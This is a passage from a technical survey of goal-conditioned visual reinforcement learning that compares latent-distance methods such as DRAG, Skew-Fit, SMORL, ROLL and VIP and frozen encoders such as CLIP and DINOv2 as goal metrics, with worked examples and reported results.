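If DRAG's weighter could choose each weight independently, the best weights would be proportional to p(x)^(−1/λ). This is Skew-Fit's formula with α = −1/λ, so Skew-Fit is a special case. Skew-Fit's weights can jump when the density estimate for a single image changes. DRAG's weighter learns 500 times more slowly than the autoencoder and tends to give similar images similar weights. Improving the density estimates by using ten latent samples per image instead of one did not improve either method.

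The experiments used four mazes, seen from above with a red dot for the agent, and a simulated robot arm that started between four walls. Success was the share of evenly spread test goals that the agent reached after 4 million steps, judged by its true state. DRAG averaged about 80%. Agents trained with RIG got stuck in a small region, while those trained with Skew-Fit's reweighting often got past the obstacles but had unstable results. All three methods drew their goals from the standard Gaussian prior to isolate the effect of the encoder, so the experiments did not test Skew-Fit's own goal sampling.

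A further comparison suggests that the encoder was the bottleneck. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MEGA, an alternative to reweighting that estimates how common each previously reached goal is and picks the least common. Adding MEGA or a similar rule to RIG helped, but even the best combination stayed below 60%. Such a rule can only choose among the available latents, and none of RIG's decoded to unexplored parts of the maze. The same rules did not improve DRAG, although SVGG, a rule that favours goals the agent reaches about half the time, did.

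DRAG makes the autoencoder cover more of the environment, but it doesn't distinguish useful images from irrelevant ones. Its weighter would also favour images of a television showing random pictures, but the test scenes included nothing like this. The agent still counts a goal as reached when its Euclidean latent distance to the goal falls below a threshold. *Imagine Beyond!* lists this as a limitation, because such distances often don't reflect the layout of the environment.

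### Reachable and relevant goals

Other recent work adds criteria besides rarity. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, describe an agent that starts each attempt in one of two unconnected rooms. If it has rarely started in the second room, a pure novelty rule sends it there even when it can't get there. Their score for a goal g from the current state s is

SUN(g|s) = V(s,g) / n_g

where n_g is the number of visits to the goal or its close neighbours. V is the expected value of γ^τ, where τ is the number of steps to the goal and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a goal 50 steps away with 10 visits scores 0.06. The agent's current position, with 500 visits, scores 0.002, and an unreachable goal scores 0 however rare it is. The agent drops a goal if V falls below its value at the time of selection.

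SUN outperformed earlier methods in mazes and in environments with traps and unreachable areas. If V were accurate, the score would also rule out a specific television picture as a goal. With camera images, however, the algorithm would have to count neighbours and recognise when it has reached a goal in some feature space, and errors in that space would affect both parts of the score.

Covering every state is also wasteful if only one task matters. *DISCOVER* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) chooses practice goals that the agent can probably reach but doesn't yet reach reliably, and that seem close to a given target. It estimates all three from an ensemble of value functions, using disagreement within the ensemble as the sign of novelty. It adjusts the balance between these criteria during training to keep the success rate on practice goals near a set level, and about 50% worked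 best. Under simplifying assumptions, the number of attempts needed before the target becomes reachable grows in proportion to its distance from the start and doesn't depend on the size of the goal space. Yang and colleagues object that ensemble disagreement takes a lot of computation and balances novelty against reachability poorly, and SUN did better in their tests.

Demonstrations can supply the direction instead. In *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*, Duan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) count how often the agent has visited each step of a demonstration. They find the last step with enough visits (for example, 100) and draw the next goal from a window around it (for example, within 10% of the demonstration's length on either side). For camera images, a step counts as visited when the pixel error is below a threshold. If the object is small, matching the arm's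 pose could be enough to count as a visit, and the goals would then advance before the robot has learned to move the object.

A curriculum of practice goals may not always be necessary. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that pursues a single hard goal from the start, with no external reward. It reports that the algorithm's learned representations change the implicit reward during training, which encourages the agent to explore until it first reaches the goal and to repeat its behaviour afterwards.

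## Why reconstruction neglects small objects

Skew-Fit and DRAG change how much weight each image gets when the autoencoder trains. Within an image, every pixel still has the same weight, whether it shows the puck, the arm or bare table. The reconstruction loss therefore barely increases when the encoder leaves out an object that covers few pixels.

### The cost of losing a puck

Take an image of 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 in all. The table is white (0). A black puck (1) covers a square of 36 pixels, and a black arm, 20 pixels wide and 50 long, covers 1,000. The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared pixel differences:

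| Mistake in the reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Puck missing | 36 |
| Puck drawn in the wrong place | 72 |
| Arm drawn 1 pixel too far to the side | 100 |
| Arm missing | 1,000 |

Omitting the arm adds 28 times as much reconstruction error as omitting the puck. Even misplacing the arm by one pixel adds more error than omitting the puck, so an encoder with limited capacity reduces error more by encoding the arm's position more precisely. If the latent doesn't specify where the puck is, drawing it in the wrong place produces twice the error of leaving it out. The reconstruction with the lowest expected error is then an average over all possible puck positions, which looks almost exactly like an empty table.

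The error from omitting an object depends on its contrast as well as its area. If the reconstruction leaves out a 36-pixel puck that is only 0.2 darker than the table, the error rises by 36 × 0.2², or about 1.4.

### When a latent coordinate goes unused

A β-VAE leaves a latent coordinate unused when using it would lower the reconstruction loss by less than the penalty for the information it carries, which is β times the coordinate's KL divergence. Researchers call this posterior collapse. *λ-VAE* (2026) lists a KL divergence near zero as one sign of collapse.

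Suppose the decoder models each pixel with Gaussian noise of variance v. A squared error of E then lowers the log-probability of the image by E/(2v). With v = 1, drawing the puck correctly raises the log-probability by 18 nats. The puck has 79 possible positions along each axis, so specifying one takes 2 ln 79, or 8.7 nats. The training objective subtracts β times this number as a penalty. Encoding the position therefore improves the objective at β = 1 but not at β = 5, where the penalty is 44 nats. A rougher position takes fewer nats but blurs the puck, and at β = 5 the penalty still exceeds the gain. Drawing the arm correctly raises the log-probability by 500 nats, so encoding its pose improves the objective at β = 5 even if the pose takes 20 nats to specify, which makes the penalty 100 nats.

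The result depends on the noise as well as on β. With v = 0.1, encoding the puck saves 180 nats of reconstruction loss, which makes it worthwhile even at β = 5. RIG also used β = 5, and its robot did push the puck towards its goals, so a high β doesn't always remove small objects from the latent code.

Linear VAEs have an exact threshold for posterior collapse. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) proves that a direction collapses when βv is at least as large as that direction's eigenvalue, which for an autoencoder is the variance of the images along it. *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023) follows training and finds a threshold in β above which collapse is the only stable outcome.

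A linear model can't describe an object's position with two numbers, so the variance from a moving object is spread over many directions. Suppose the puck and the arm are each equally likely to be anywhere in the image and wrap around at the edges. The direction with the most variance then has a variance of about 0.18 for the puck and 117 for the arm. This is a ratio of about 650, though the arm has only 28 times as many pixels. With β = 1 and v = 1, a linear VAE would not encode the puck at all.

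### Absent or outweighed

A latent distance can depend little or not at all on the puck's position, either because the latent doesn't encode that position or because changes in it move the latent only slightly. Suppose that moving the puck across the table shifts the latent by 0.3 and moving the arm shifts it by 3. The robot can then remove most of the distance by matching the arm's pose in the goal image, even though the latent still encodes where the puck is.

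Two tests help tell these failures apart. The first is a probe, a simple regression from the latent to the puck's true position, fitted on some images and tested on others. The second is to move the puck, encode the new view and check whether the puck also moves in the decoded image.

| | Puck absent | Puck outweighed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Fails | Succeeds |
| Decoded image | No puck, or one that doesn't follow | Puck usually follows |
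| Latent distance when only the puck moves | Unchanged | Changes slightly |

A positive result from either test is more informative than a negative one, because a probe can fail when the position is stored in a form that a simple regression can't read, and a decoder can fail to draw something that the latent contains. Neither test measures how much the puck affects the distance, so the comparison in the last row is needed for that.

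*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports on a task in which an agent moves between two rooms. The latent states encoded the agent's position, but latent distance didn't rise steadily with true distance. A probe fitted on 350 positions explained 99% of the variance in 150 others, and the distance between its predicted positions had a correlation of 0.99 with true distance.

### Objects that models missed

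*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) noted this problem early. Its VAE reproduced irrelevant brick patterns on the walls of a Doom level but failed to reproduce the road tiles that mattered to the task in a car-racing game. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested training the VAE together with a model that predicts rewards, but noted that the VAE might then need retraining for each new task.

Hu and colleagues measured how much the arm dominates pixel costs, and it can dominate latent distances too. Xie and colleagues planned with the latents of a deep spatial autoencoder, which encodes an image as the coordinates of a few feature points. In the plan they show, the robot tries to match the arm's position in the example image and ignores the task entirely.

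More recent evidence comes from *IntPhys 2* (2025), a test of intuitive physics in which the video model Cosmos stopped reconstructing a small ball after a few frames, even though the ball was still visible in the input. The paper suggests that the ball's size caused this but calls the explanation speculative. The test also used a much reduced frame rate.

*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) varied the size of a ball to test what video models retain once the ball is hidden. One model, VideoMAE, learns by filling in missing pixels. For a ball 32 pixels wide in a 224-pixel frame, the readout from the large version of VideoMAE gave a probability of 1.00 that the ball was present, then 0.93, 0.13 and 0. For a 16-pixel ball, the probability started at 0.40, and for smaller balls it was 0 throughout. The test measures encoding and memory together, so it doesn't show that the encoder misses small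 balls in plain view.

The resolution of the latent grid also limits the reconstruction of small objects. *TOGBench* (2026), a benchmark for generating aerial images, notes that an object less than about 8 pixels across can share a single latent cell with its surroundings. Weighting such an object more heavily in the training loss can't recover details that the grid is too coarse to hold.

### Does dropping reconstruction help?

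If pixel error causes the neglect, an encoder trained without it might avoid the problem. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *R2-Dreamer* by modifying DreamerV3, an agent whose world model learns partly by reconstructing images. They removed the decoder and trained the model's state to match the image embedding, while keeping the matched coordinates from duplicating one another. They then shrank important objects in five control tasks, making the target in one task a third of its normal size and the ball in another a twelfth.

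Their agent clearly outperformed DreamerV3 on these tasks. It also outperformed agents that had no decoder and relied on randomly shifted images. Adding random shifts to their agent made it much worse. So removing the decoder isn't enough, because the replacement objective can also lose small objects. All these agents also learned from task rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether distances to a goal image would improve.

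Liu and Ding (2026), in *DOCK*, tested such distances directly. They used DINO and V-JEPA encoders, which learn without reconstructing pixels and output a feature vector for each patch of the image. In simulated kitchens, they executed 300 candidate action sequences from each of 360 states and compared the resulting images with the goal. This removed any error from a world model. The squared feature differences for one DINO encoder broke down as follows:

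| Part of the image | Share of the cost |
|---|---|
| Background | 64.1% |
| Robot | 33.1% |
| Object | 2.8% |

The object accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in cost between candidates, so it had almost no effect on which one the planner would choose. The distance sums over patches, and a small object covers few of them. The object therefore has little weight in the distance, as it would in a pixel reconstruction loss, even though the encoder never learned to reconstruct pixels.

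Removing the robot from the images didn't solve this. In 21 tasks that required placing an object, the rank correlation between feature distance and the object's true distance from its goal was at most 0.11 for six encoders. The correlation reached 0.87 for the distance between the centres of the object's masks, which mark the pixels it covers.

It is less clear whether the object's position was missing from the features or present but outweighed. Probes on the whole image could predict the hand's distance from the object, with a correlation of 0.94, but not the object's distance from its goal (0.01). When Liu and Ding averaged only the features under the object's mask and trained a readout on the result, the second correlation rose to 0.86 with the encoder unchanged. However, the mask reveals where the object is, so this doesn't prove that the features alone contained a usable position.

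*Tracking Is Not Permanence* found that V-JEPA 2 also lost information about the hidden ball. The readout fell from 0.83 to 0.05 at the second step, but stayed at 0.73 or above for six steps in a version trained with a different masking scheme. The information an encoder retains therefore depends on the details of its training objective, not only on whether it reconstructs pixels.

### A separate distance for each object

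Another approach gives each object its own latent and measures its distance from the goal separately. *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2020) does this in an agent called SMORL. Its encoder, SCALOR, learns from video to split a scene into a background and a set of objects. For each object it outputs an appearance vector, z^what, and a vector for position and size, z^where.

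The goal is one object in a new place. To compute the reward, SMORL finds the detected object k whose appearance is closest to the goal object's. The reward is

r = −||z_k^where − z_g^where||

If no detected object looks similar enough, the agent receives a fixed penalty. Suppose the puck is at (0.5, 0.3), its goal is (0.2, 0.7), and we ignore size. The reward is then −0.5, regardless of how many pixels the puck covers or where the arm is.

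During training, the agent picks an object from the first view and samples a new position for it. At test time, SCALOR splits the goal image into objects, and the agent works through them one at a time. RIG instead uses a single distance, so the agent has to get every object into place at once.

Zadaianchuk and colleagues compared SMORL with RIG and Skew-Fit on simulated tasks with one or two pucks. SMORL matched the better of these two methods when the pucks started in fixed positions and did significantly better when the starting positions were random. In a separate test with true positions and three or four pucks, SMORL could still rearrange pucks while a standard agent failed to rearrange any, which shows the benefit of working on one object at a time.

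With camera images, SMORL still performed much worse than an agent given the true positions. Zadaianchuk and colleagues suspect that occluded objects, false detections and poor matches caused the gap. SCALOR also learns by reconstruction, so a very small object may never get its own latent. The separate distance gives detected objects enough weight but can't recover objects that SCALOR fails to detect.

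An earlier version of the reward followed objects with SCALOR's tracker, and the agent learned to exploit it. The agent held the arm directly above a puck until the tracker transferred the puck's label to the arm, then moved the arm to the puck's goal, which raised the reward without moving the puck.

SMORL also assumes the agent can move each object without disturbing the others. *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels* (Haramati, Daniel and Tamar, 2024) drops this assumption. Its policy receives all the objects from several camera views and learns how they interact, which allows tasks where the order of moves matters. The reward uses a version of the Chamfer distance, which pairs each item in one set with the nearest item in the other and averages the distances. Agents trained with up to three objects could handle six, and more than ten in some tasks.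 The encoder is trained beforehand on images from random actions and doesn't identify which objects matter, so the policy has to learn this.

*ROLL* (Wang, Narasimhan et al., 2020) keeps the β-VAE but removes the background and the robot from its input. It first trains a segmentation network to recognise the robot, using recordings of the robot moving alone. A second β-VAE then learns from images of only the objects, and its latents provide the reward. In five simulated tasks, the robot learned much faster than with earlier methods.

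Removing the arm stops it from taking up latent capacity or dominating the distance, but drawing a 36-pixel puck still reduces the reconstruction error by the same amount, so the puck can still disappear from the latent if β is too high. ROLL also requires a static background. When the arm hides the object, the segmented image can be empty, so a recurrent network estimates the object's latent from earlier views.

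Liu and Ding go further and train the object's features to measure distance in metres. While a robot holds an object, its joint angles reveal how far the gripper, and therefore the object, has moved. They used about 404,000 pairs of images with known displacements to train the encoder and a readout. The distance between two readouts then serves as the planning cost:

| Cost | Tasks solved, robot hidden | Tasks solved, robot visible |
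|---|---|---|
| Best feature distance without further training | 9 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Best mask-based distance | 10 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Trained object distance (DINO) | 15 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| True object distance | 15 of 21 | 15 of 21 |

The planner failed on five of the same tasks even when it was given the true distance, so most of the remaining failures probably come from the search. The method needs an object mask for every image, which the simulator supplied, and it can't score a goal image where the object is hidden. The planner also used simulated outcomes instead of a world model's predictions. In new kitchens with new kinds of object, the planner solved at most six of nine tasks using the trained cost functions with the robot hidden, and at most three with it visible.

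### Predicting what differs from the goal

Finding objects is unnecessary if the goal image already shows what has to change. Nair, Savarese and Finn (2020), in *Goal-Aware Prediction*, keep reconstruction but change its target. Their encoder receives both the current view s_t and the goal image s_g, and the decoder reconstructs the difference:

s_g − s_t

The method removes everything that looks the same in both images, such as the static background. In the 84-by-84 example, the table leaves no non-zero pixels and a displaced puck leaves 72. But an arm completely outside its pictured position leaves 2,000, so the ratio of arm pixels to puck pixels stays the same.

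The method also relies on a result about planning errors. Let c_1 be the true cost of the best action sequence and c_i that of another. The planner stays within ε of the best cost if the model's error is below ε on the best sequence and below (c_i − c_1) − ε on every sequence more than ε worse. If the best cost is 1 and ε is 1, the error can be up to 1 on a sequence with a cost of 3, and up to 4 on one with a cost of 6. Accuracy therefore matters most for good sequences, and as these approach the goal, the difference image contains less and becomes easier to predict.

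The model was trained on 2,000 episodes of random actions, with the last frame of each 30-step clip as the goal. Over 1,000 test sequences, it had a higher average error than the alternatives but the lowest error on the ten best. With CEM planning, success rates rose by 10 to 20 percentage points on three of four simulated tasks, including one where the robot had to push two blocks.

On recorded videos of real robots, the method tracked a small spoon that a standard video model ignored. A version that received the goal but still reconstructed the full image did about equally well on these recordings, so the benefit there may come from knowing the goal rather than from reconstructing the difference. Nair, Savarese and Finn expect the method to be less suitable for scenes with moving distractors or changing light, because these also appear in the difference image.

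*TaskSense* (2026) uses a learned attention mechanism to filter the image for regions relevant to the task before encoding it. The world model still learns by reconstruction.

### Masks as goals

A mask can also replace the goal image. In *General and Efficient Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning using Object-Agnostic Masks*, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025) mark the target object's pixels in a black-and-white channel added to the robot's camera image. The mask updates at every step. It looks much the same for an apple as for a toy duck, so the policy doesn't have to recognise each object.

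The mask can also supply the reward. If the target covers a fraction R′ of the image, the reward is

R = 2/(1 + e^(−10R′)) − 1

The reward is 0.05 when the target covers 1% of the view, 0.46 at 10% and 0.99 at 50%. A small target still gives a small reward, but the formula amplifies early gains in coverage, and neither the arm nor the background contributes to the reward.

In simulated reaching tasks with perfect masks, robots reached 99.9% of targets, both for objects used in training and for new ones. Robots given the target's exact 3D position reached about 99%. The reward in these tests was based on the true distance to the target, but the mask-size reward later gave similar results. Policies that received a close-up photograph of the target learned poorly.

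*Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a task in which the robot had to pick up one of several objects. Nine of 11 training runs with masks and mask-based rewards exceeded 90% success, compared with two of 11 with 3D positions and distance-based rewards. The robot received the mask reward only when the target was between the gripper's fingers, which encouraged it to line up its grasp. It also received touch signals and a reward for lift height, so the mask didn't define the whole task.

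Outside simulation, the method depends on a detector that can find the target. On a real arm, Detic worked much better than Grounding DINO as the detector. The mask-size reward also assumes that the camera is mounted on the robot, because the target has to grow in the image as the robot approaches. The mask shows which object to approach but not where to put it. A robot that has to push a puck into the far left corner would need a second mask or some other way to specify the destination.

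## Frozen pretrained encoders as goal metrics

RIG, Skew-Fit and DRAG all train their encoders on images from the robot's own camera. It takes less work to reuse an encoder already trained on other data, often millions of internet pictures or many hours of video, and keep it frozen. The encoder can then compare the camera view with a goal image before the robot has moved.

Some frozen encoders also allow goals other than images of the robot's own scene. RIG needs such an image, so a person usually has to do the task first and photograph the result. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) object in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* that this defeats the purpose of having a robot. They tried internet pictures, drawings and short instructions instead.

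The drawback is that most of these encoders were not trained to measure progress on any task, so the meaning of a small distance depends on which images the training placed close together.

### What the training places close together

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on about 400 million captioned images from the internet. Training raises the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers it for mismatched pairs. The distance between two image embeddings should therefore reflect details that captions often include, such as whether a door is open, more than details they rarely include, such as the position of a puck in centimetres.

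DINOv2 and I-JEPA learn from images without captions. DINOv2 learns to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same image, and I-JEPA learns to predict the latents of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. Both output a vector for each image patch, so distances between images computed from these vectors should reflect what appears where.

R3M and VIP learn from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks. R3M trains on frame order and written descriptions of the videos. VIP needs no descriptions and trains the distance between latents to represent the number of steps left to the goal. LIV, a 2023 method by several of VIP's developers, combines images with language. V-JEPA 2 also learns from video, but it trains by predicting the latents of hidden regions, without using a goal.

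| Training signal | Encoders | What a small distance should mean |
|---|---|---|
| Images with captions | CLIP | One caption would fit both views |
| Images alone | DINOv2, I-JEPA | Similar things are in similar places |
| Order of events in human videos | R3M, VIP, LIV | Few steps separate the views |
| Hidden parts of videos | V-JEPA 2 | The scenes have similar content and motion |

These are only expectations, and a robot's camera images can differ a lot from the training data.

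### Distance to a sentence or a borrowed picture

With CLIP, the reward for a camera view s and an instruction l is the cosine similarity of their latents:

R(s) = e_I(s) · e_T(l) / (||e_I(s)|| ||e_T(l)||)

Here e_I is the image encoder and e_T the text encoder. For a goal image g, e_I(g) takes the place of e_T(l).

An internet picture of an open microwave differs from the robot's view in many irrelevant ways, such as the kitchen and the make of the microwave. Cui and colleagues therefore compare changes instead of single images. The user supplies a picture g₀ of a closed microwave and a picture g of an open one, and the score is

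cos(e(s_t) − e(s₀), e(g) − e(g₀))

where s₀ is the robot's first view. Anything that contributes equally to both latents in a pair cancels out.

This score measures the kind of change better than the amount. If opening the door moved the latent in a straight line towards the goal, the score would be 1 from the first centimetre until the door was fully open. Real latents don't move in straight lines, and in one example the score rises as the robot opens a cabinet.

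Cui and colleagues tested the scores on recorded attempts at tasks in a simulated kitchen, some of which had failed. They ranked the images by similarity to the goal and counted how many of the top 25 showed the task done. They compared CLIP with MoCo, a self-supervised encoder, and ResNet, an image classifier, both trained on the ImageNet photo collection. The averages over six tasks were:

| Goal | CLIP | MoCo | ResNet |
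|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the same scene | 90.8% | 86.8% | 77.7% |
| Internet pictures | 60.7% | 43.3% | 29.9% |
| Drawings | 41.9% | 29.3% | 24.8% |
| Text | 9.8% | – | – |

Picking images at random would have scored 11.4%. The search was harder when the images came from attempts at all the tasks, and CLIP's score with internet pictures fell to 37.0%, about 14 times the chance level for that search.

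CLIP didn't keep its lead on real videos of people opening doors, drawers and other objects. With goals taken from other videos, ResNet and MoCo scored about 90% and CLIP only 47%, so an encoder's good result in one visual setting is weak evidence of how it will do in another.

The similarity could also serve as a reward. Cui and colleagues used it to train a policy on recorded attempts, and the policy achieved 91% of an expert's return, compared with 81% for a policy that imitated the recordings. However, the reward only had to distinguish better from worse behaviour within existing recordings. An agent that learns by trial and error will also reach views that nobody recorded, and some of these may get high rewards by mistake.

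### Removing differences the goal doesn't mention

In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained reinforcement learning agents with CLIP rewards. They also proposed a correction that uses a second sentence, the baseline, to describe the scene without the goal. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot".

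Let g, b and s be the latents of the goal sentence, the baseline and the camera view, all scaled to length 1. Let L be the line through b and g, and proj_L(s) the point on it closest to s. The corrected reward is

R(s) = 1 − ½ ||α proj_L(s) + (1 − α)s − g||²

With α = 0, this is the ordinary cosine similarity, because ||s − g||² equals 2 − 2 s·g for vectors of length 1. With α = 1, it depends only on the position along the line from baseline to goal.

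Suppose latents had three coordinates, with b = (1, 0, 0) and g = (0, 1, 0), and the third coordinate reflected the background. View A, at (0, 0.8, 0.6), shows the robot kneeling in front of an unusual background. View B, at (0.5, 0.87, 0), shows the robot only halfway down, in front of a plain background.

| α | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
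| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Plain cosine similarity gives the half-kneeling robot the higher score, and the projection corrects this. The projection would make the scores worse if the third coordinate reflected something that mattered, such as the position of the robot's arms. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore tune α, and most intermediate values gave better rewards than 0 or 1.

The method was first tested on MountainCar, a standard task in which a car has to get up a hill. With the usual simple graphics, the reward was highest in roughly the right place but uneven elsewhere, and the agent failed to learn. After realistic textures were added, the agent succeeded every time for most values of α.

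The main experiment tested eight poses on a simulated humanoid, with each pose described in one sentence and no projection. For each pose, a person watched 100 attempts and counted those in which the robot held the pose at least half the time. Kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits all scored 100%. Putting the hands on the hips scored 64%, and standing on one leg and crossing the arms both scored 0%. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this robot because its feet are round.

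Agents trained with the largest CLIP model public in 2023 succeeded at kneeling 100% of the time, while those trained with any of three smaller models never did. Agreement between the reward and human labels improved smoothly with model size, so it couldn't be used to predict the size at which agents would start to succeed. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, also found that larger models gave more accurate rewards and more capable agents in two other visual settings.

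These results come from the CLIP models of 2023, and Rocamonde and colleagues expected stronger models to avoid many of the failures. Stronger vision-language models also have uses other than measuring distance, such as helping to choose the goal image in *GoalLadder*.

### Training the distance to count steps

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, noticed that encoders that work well as a policy's input often give poor rewards. Their method, VIP, treats every video clip as a successful attempt to reach its last frame, so the value of a frame is the negative of the discounted number of steps left. VIP represents this value as the negative of the latent distance d(s, g) = ||e(s) − e(g)||, so it needs no separate value network.

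If s′ is the frame after s, a correct value requires

d(s, g) = 1 + γ d(s′, g)

where γ is the discount factor. Training minimises

(1 − γ) E[d(s₀, g)] + log E[exp(1 + γ d(s′, g) − d(s, g))]

The first term pulls the clip's first frame s₀ towards its last frame g. The second term penalises frames that are too close to the goal compared with the frame that follows. The 1 becomes 0 when s is the goal. Ma and colleagues print the two distances in the exponent with their signs reversed, but their derivation leads to the form given here.

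When the condition holds exactly, a view k steps from the goal has a distance of (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.98, this is 9.1 for ten steps, 31.8 for 50 and 43.4 for 100, and it never exceeds 50. The last step before the goal reduces the distance by 1, but a step 100 steps away reduces it by only 0.14. Even a perfectly trained VIP distance therefore gives a weaker signal far from the goal.

The loss contains no actions, so videos of people are enough for training. But it counts a person's steps, and a movement that is easy for a person may be slow or impossible for a robot. The videos also contain few of the odd situations a robot gets into by mistake.

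VIP's reward is how much the distance to the goal falls from one view to the next, d(s, g) − d(s′, g). Without discounting, the rewards over an attempt add up to the starting distance minus the final distance.

Ma and colleagues tested this reward on 12 simulated kitchen tasks, each seen from three cameras. A planner sampled action sequences and tried them directly in the simulator, so errors in a world model could not affect the results. The planner solved about 30% of the tasks with VIP and substantially fewer with R3M, CLIP and encoders trained on ImageNet, although all used the same architecture. When the planner sampled more sequences, its success rate rose to 44% with VIP but often fell with R3M and ResNet. R3M is the closest comparison because it learned from the same collection of videos as VIP.

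They also trained a real robot arm on about 20 demonstrations per task. One policy imitated every step equally. The other gave more weight to steps with a higher reward. The table shows success rates over ten attempts:

| Task | VIP, weighted | VIP, equal | R3M, weighted | R3M, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Push a bottle | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Place a melon | 60% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
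| Fold a towel | 90% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Both VIP columns use the same encoder for the policy's input, so the difference between them comes from the reward. The difference is at least 40 percentage points on every task, which is large even for ten attempts. However, the reward only had to pick out the important steps in demonstrations that were already good, which is easier than guiding a search.

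VIP was a clear advance in 2022, but recent work on planning has focused on general-purpose encoders. *Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling* (Ko, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares R3M, CLIP and DINOv2 in a system that generates videos of possible plans. DINOv2 led to the most accurate videos, by small margins. The encoder was used to capture hidden properties such as friction, so the result doesn't show how the three compare as goal distances.

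### One vector or a grid of patches

CLIP and VIP reduce each image to one vector. DINOv2, I-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 can supply a grid of vectors, which the planner compares patch by patch. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, use the cost

c = (1/ND) Σ_i Σ_j (z_ij − z_g,ij)²

where i runs over N patches and j over the D coordinates of each patch vector. Their I-JEPA encoder has 256 patches with 1,280 coordinates each, or 327,680 numbers per image.

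Averaging the patch vectors is a simple way to get one vector per image. Let δ_i be the difference between the view and the goal at patch i, and δ̄ the average of these differences. Then

(1/N) Σ_i ||δ_i||² = ||δ̄||² + (1/N) Σ_i ||δ_i − δ̄||²

The left side is the patch distance, apart from the factor 1/D. The distance between the averaged vectors keeps only ||δ̄||² and loses the part that varies across the image.

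For example, suppose each patch vector depended only on what the patch showed, and the puck was in a different patch from the one in the goal image. The patch containing the puck would differ from the goal by some vector u, and the patch where it belongs by −u. These cancel in the average, so the whole-image distance would be zero even with the puck in the wrong place. The patch distance would be nonzero but, like pixel error, it would be the same whether the puck was one patch away or ten.

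Real encoders mix information between patches, so each patch's vector also depends on the surrounding patches and the patch's position in the image. This can restore some of the missing slope. CLIP's vector isn't a plain average either, and it can contain some information about position.

A grid still gives small objects little weight, as Liu and Ding's kitchen tests showed. Much of the grid may also be unnecessary. *Causal-JEPA* (ICML 2026) represents scenes with one latent per object, and it planned about as well as patch-based world models while using 1% as many latent features.

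### Planning with frozen patches

DINO-WM (2024) combines frozen DINOv2 patch features with a world model and plans with CEM. V-JEPA 2-AC (2025) uses the same structure, with V-JEPA 2 as the encoder. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) illustrates this kind of planner with L1 distance as the terminal cost.

*What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the original results. DINO-WM beat DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on goal images when none of them received rewards. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 normally rely on rewards, so this put them at a disadvantage. On real arms, V-JEPA 2-AC beat Octo, a policy that maps images and instructions directly to actions. In that test, the planner received images of intermediate stages, so the latent distance only had to guide the arm over short stretches.

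Terver and colleagues then varied the components of such systems one at a time. Planning worked clearly better with DINO encoders than with V-JEPA encoders of the same size and with the same number of patches. The newer DINOv3 beat DINOv2 only on realistic images and did worse on simple mazes. CEM with Euclidean distance (L2) was the best planner overall, and L2 beat L1 in every planning setup. But they trained their world models on squared error, which may favour L2.

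Their best combination of ingredients compared with the earlier systems as follows:

| Test | DINO-WM | V-JEPA 2-AC | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 81.6 | – | 83.9 |
| Two rooms and a wall | 64.1 | – | 78.8 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 66.0 | – | 70.2 |
| Reaching with an arm | 44.8 | – | 58.2 |
| Reaching around a wall | 35.1 | – | 41.6 |
| Reaching in a simulated kitchen | 19.1 | 16.2 | 25.4 |
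| Placing in a simulated kitchen | 21.7 | 33.1 | 30.7 |
| Recordings of a real arm | 39.4 | 42.9 | 48.2 |

All rows except the last show success rates in percent. The last row measures how closely the planned actions matched the recorded ones in 16 videos, so no robot carried out these plans. The kitchen results have error margins of 7 to 17 points, too wide for a firm ranking. The V-JEPA 2-AC scores come from a version that Terver and colleagues retrained after fixing a bug.

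The advantage of DINO encoders may come from easier prediction rather than a better distance. Terver and colleagues suggest that DINO separates objects more sharply, so a moving object changes only a few patches and the world model can predict the change more easily. In Liu and Ding's tests, feature distance was a poor guide even without prediction errors.

An alternative to using frozen features is to train the encoder together with the world model, as Maes and colleagues do. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) warn in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* that the planning cost may not reflect closeness to the goal. They reshape the latent space of a jointly trained encoder, and planning worked better in the reshaped space than in the original on manipulation and navigation tasks.

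### Lost positions and misleading matches

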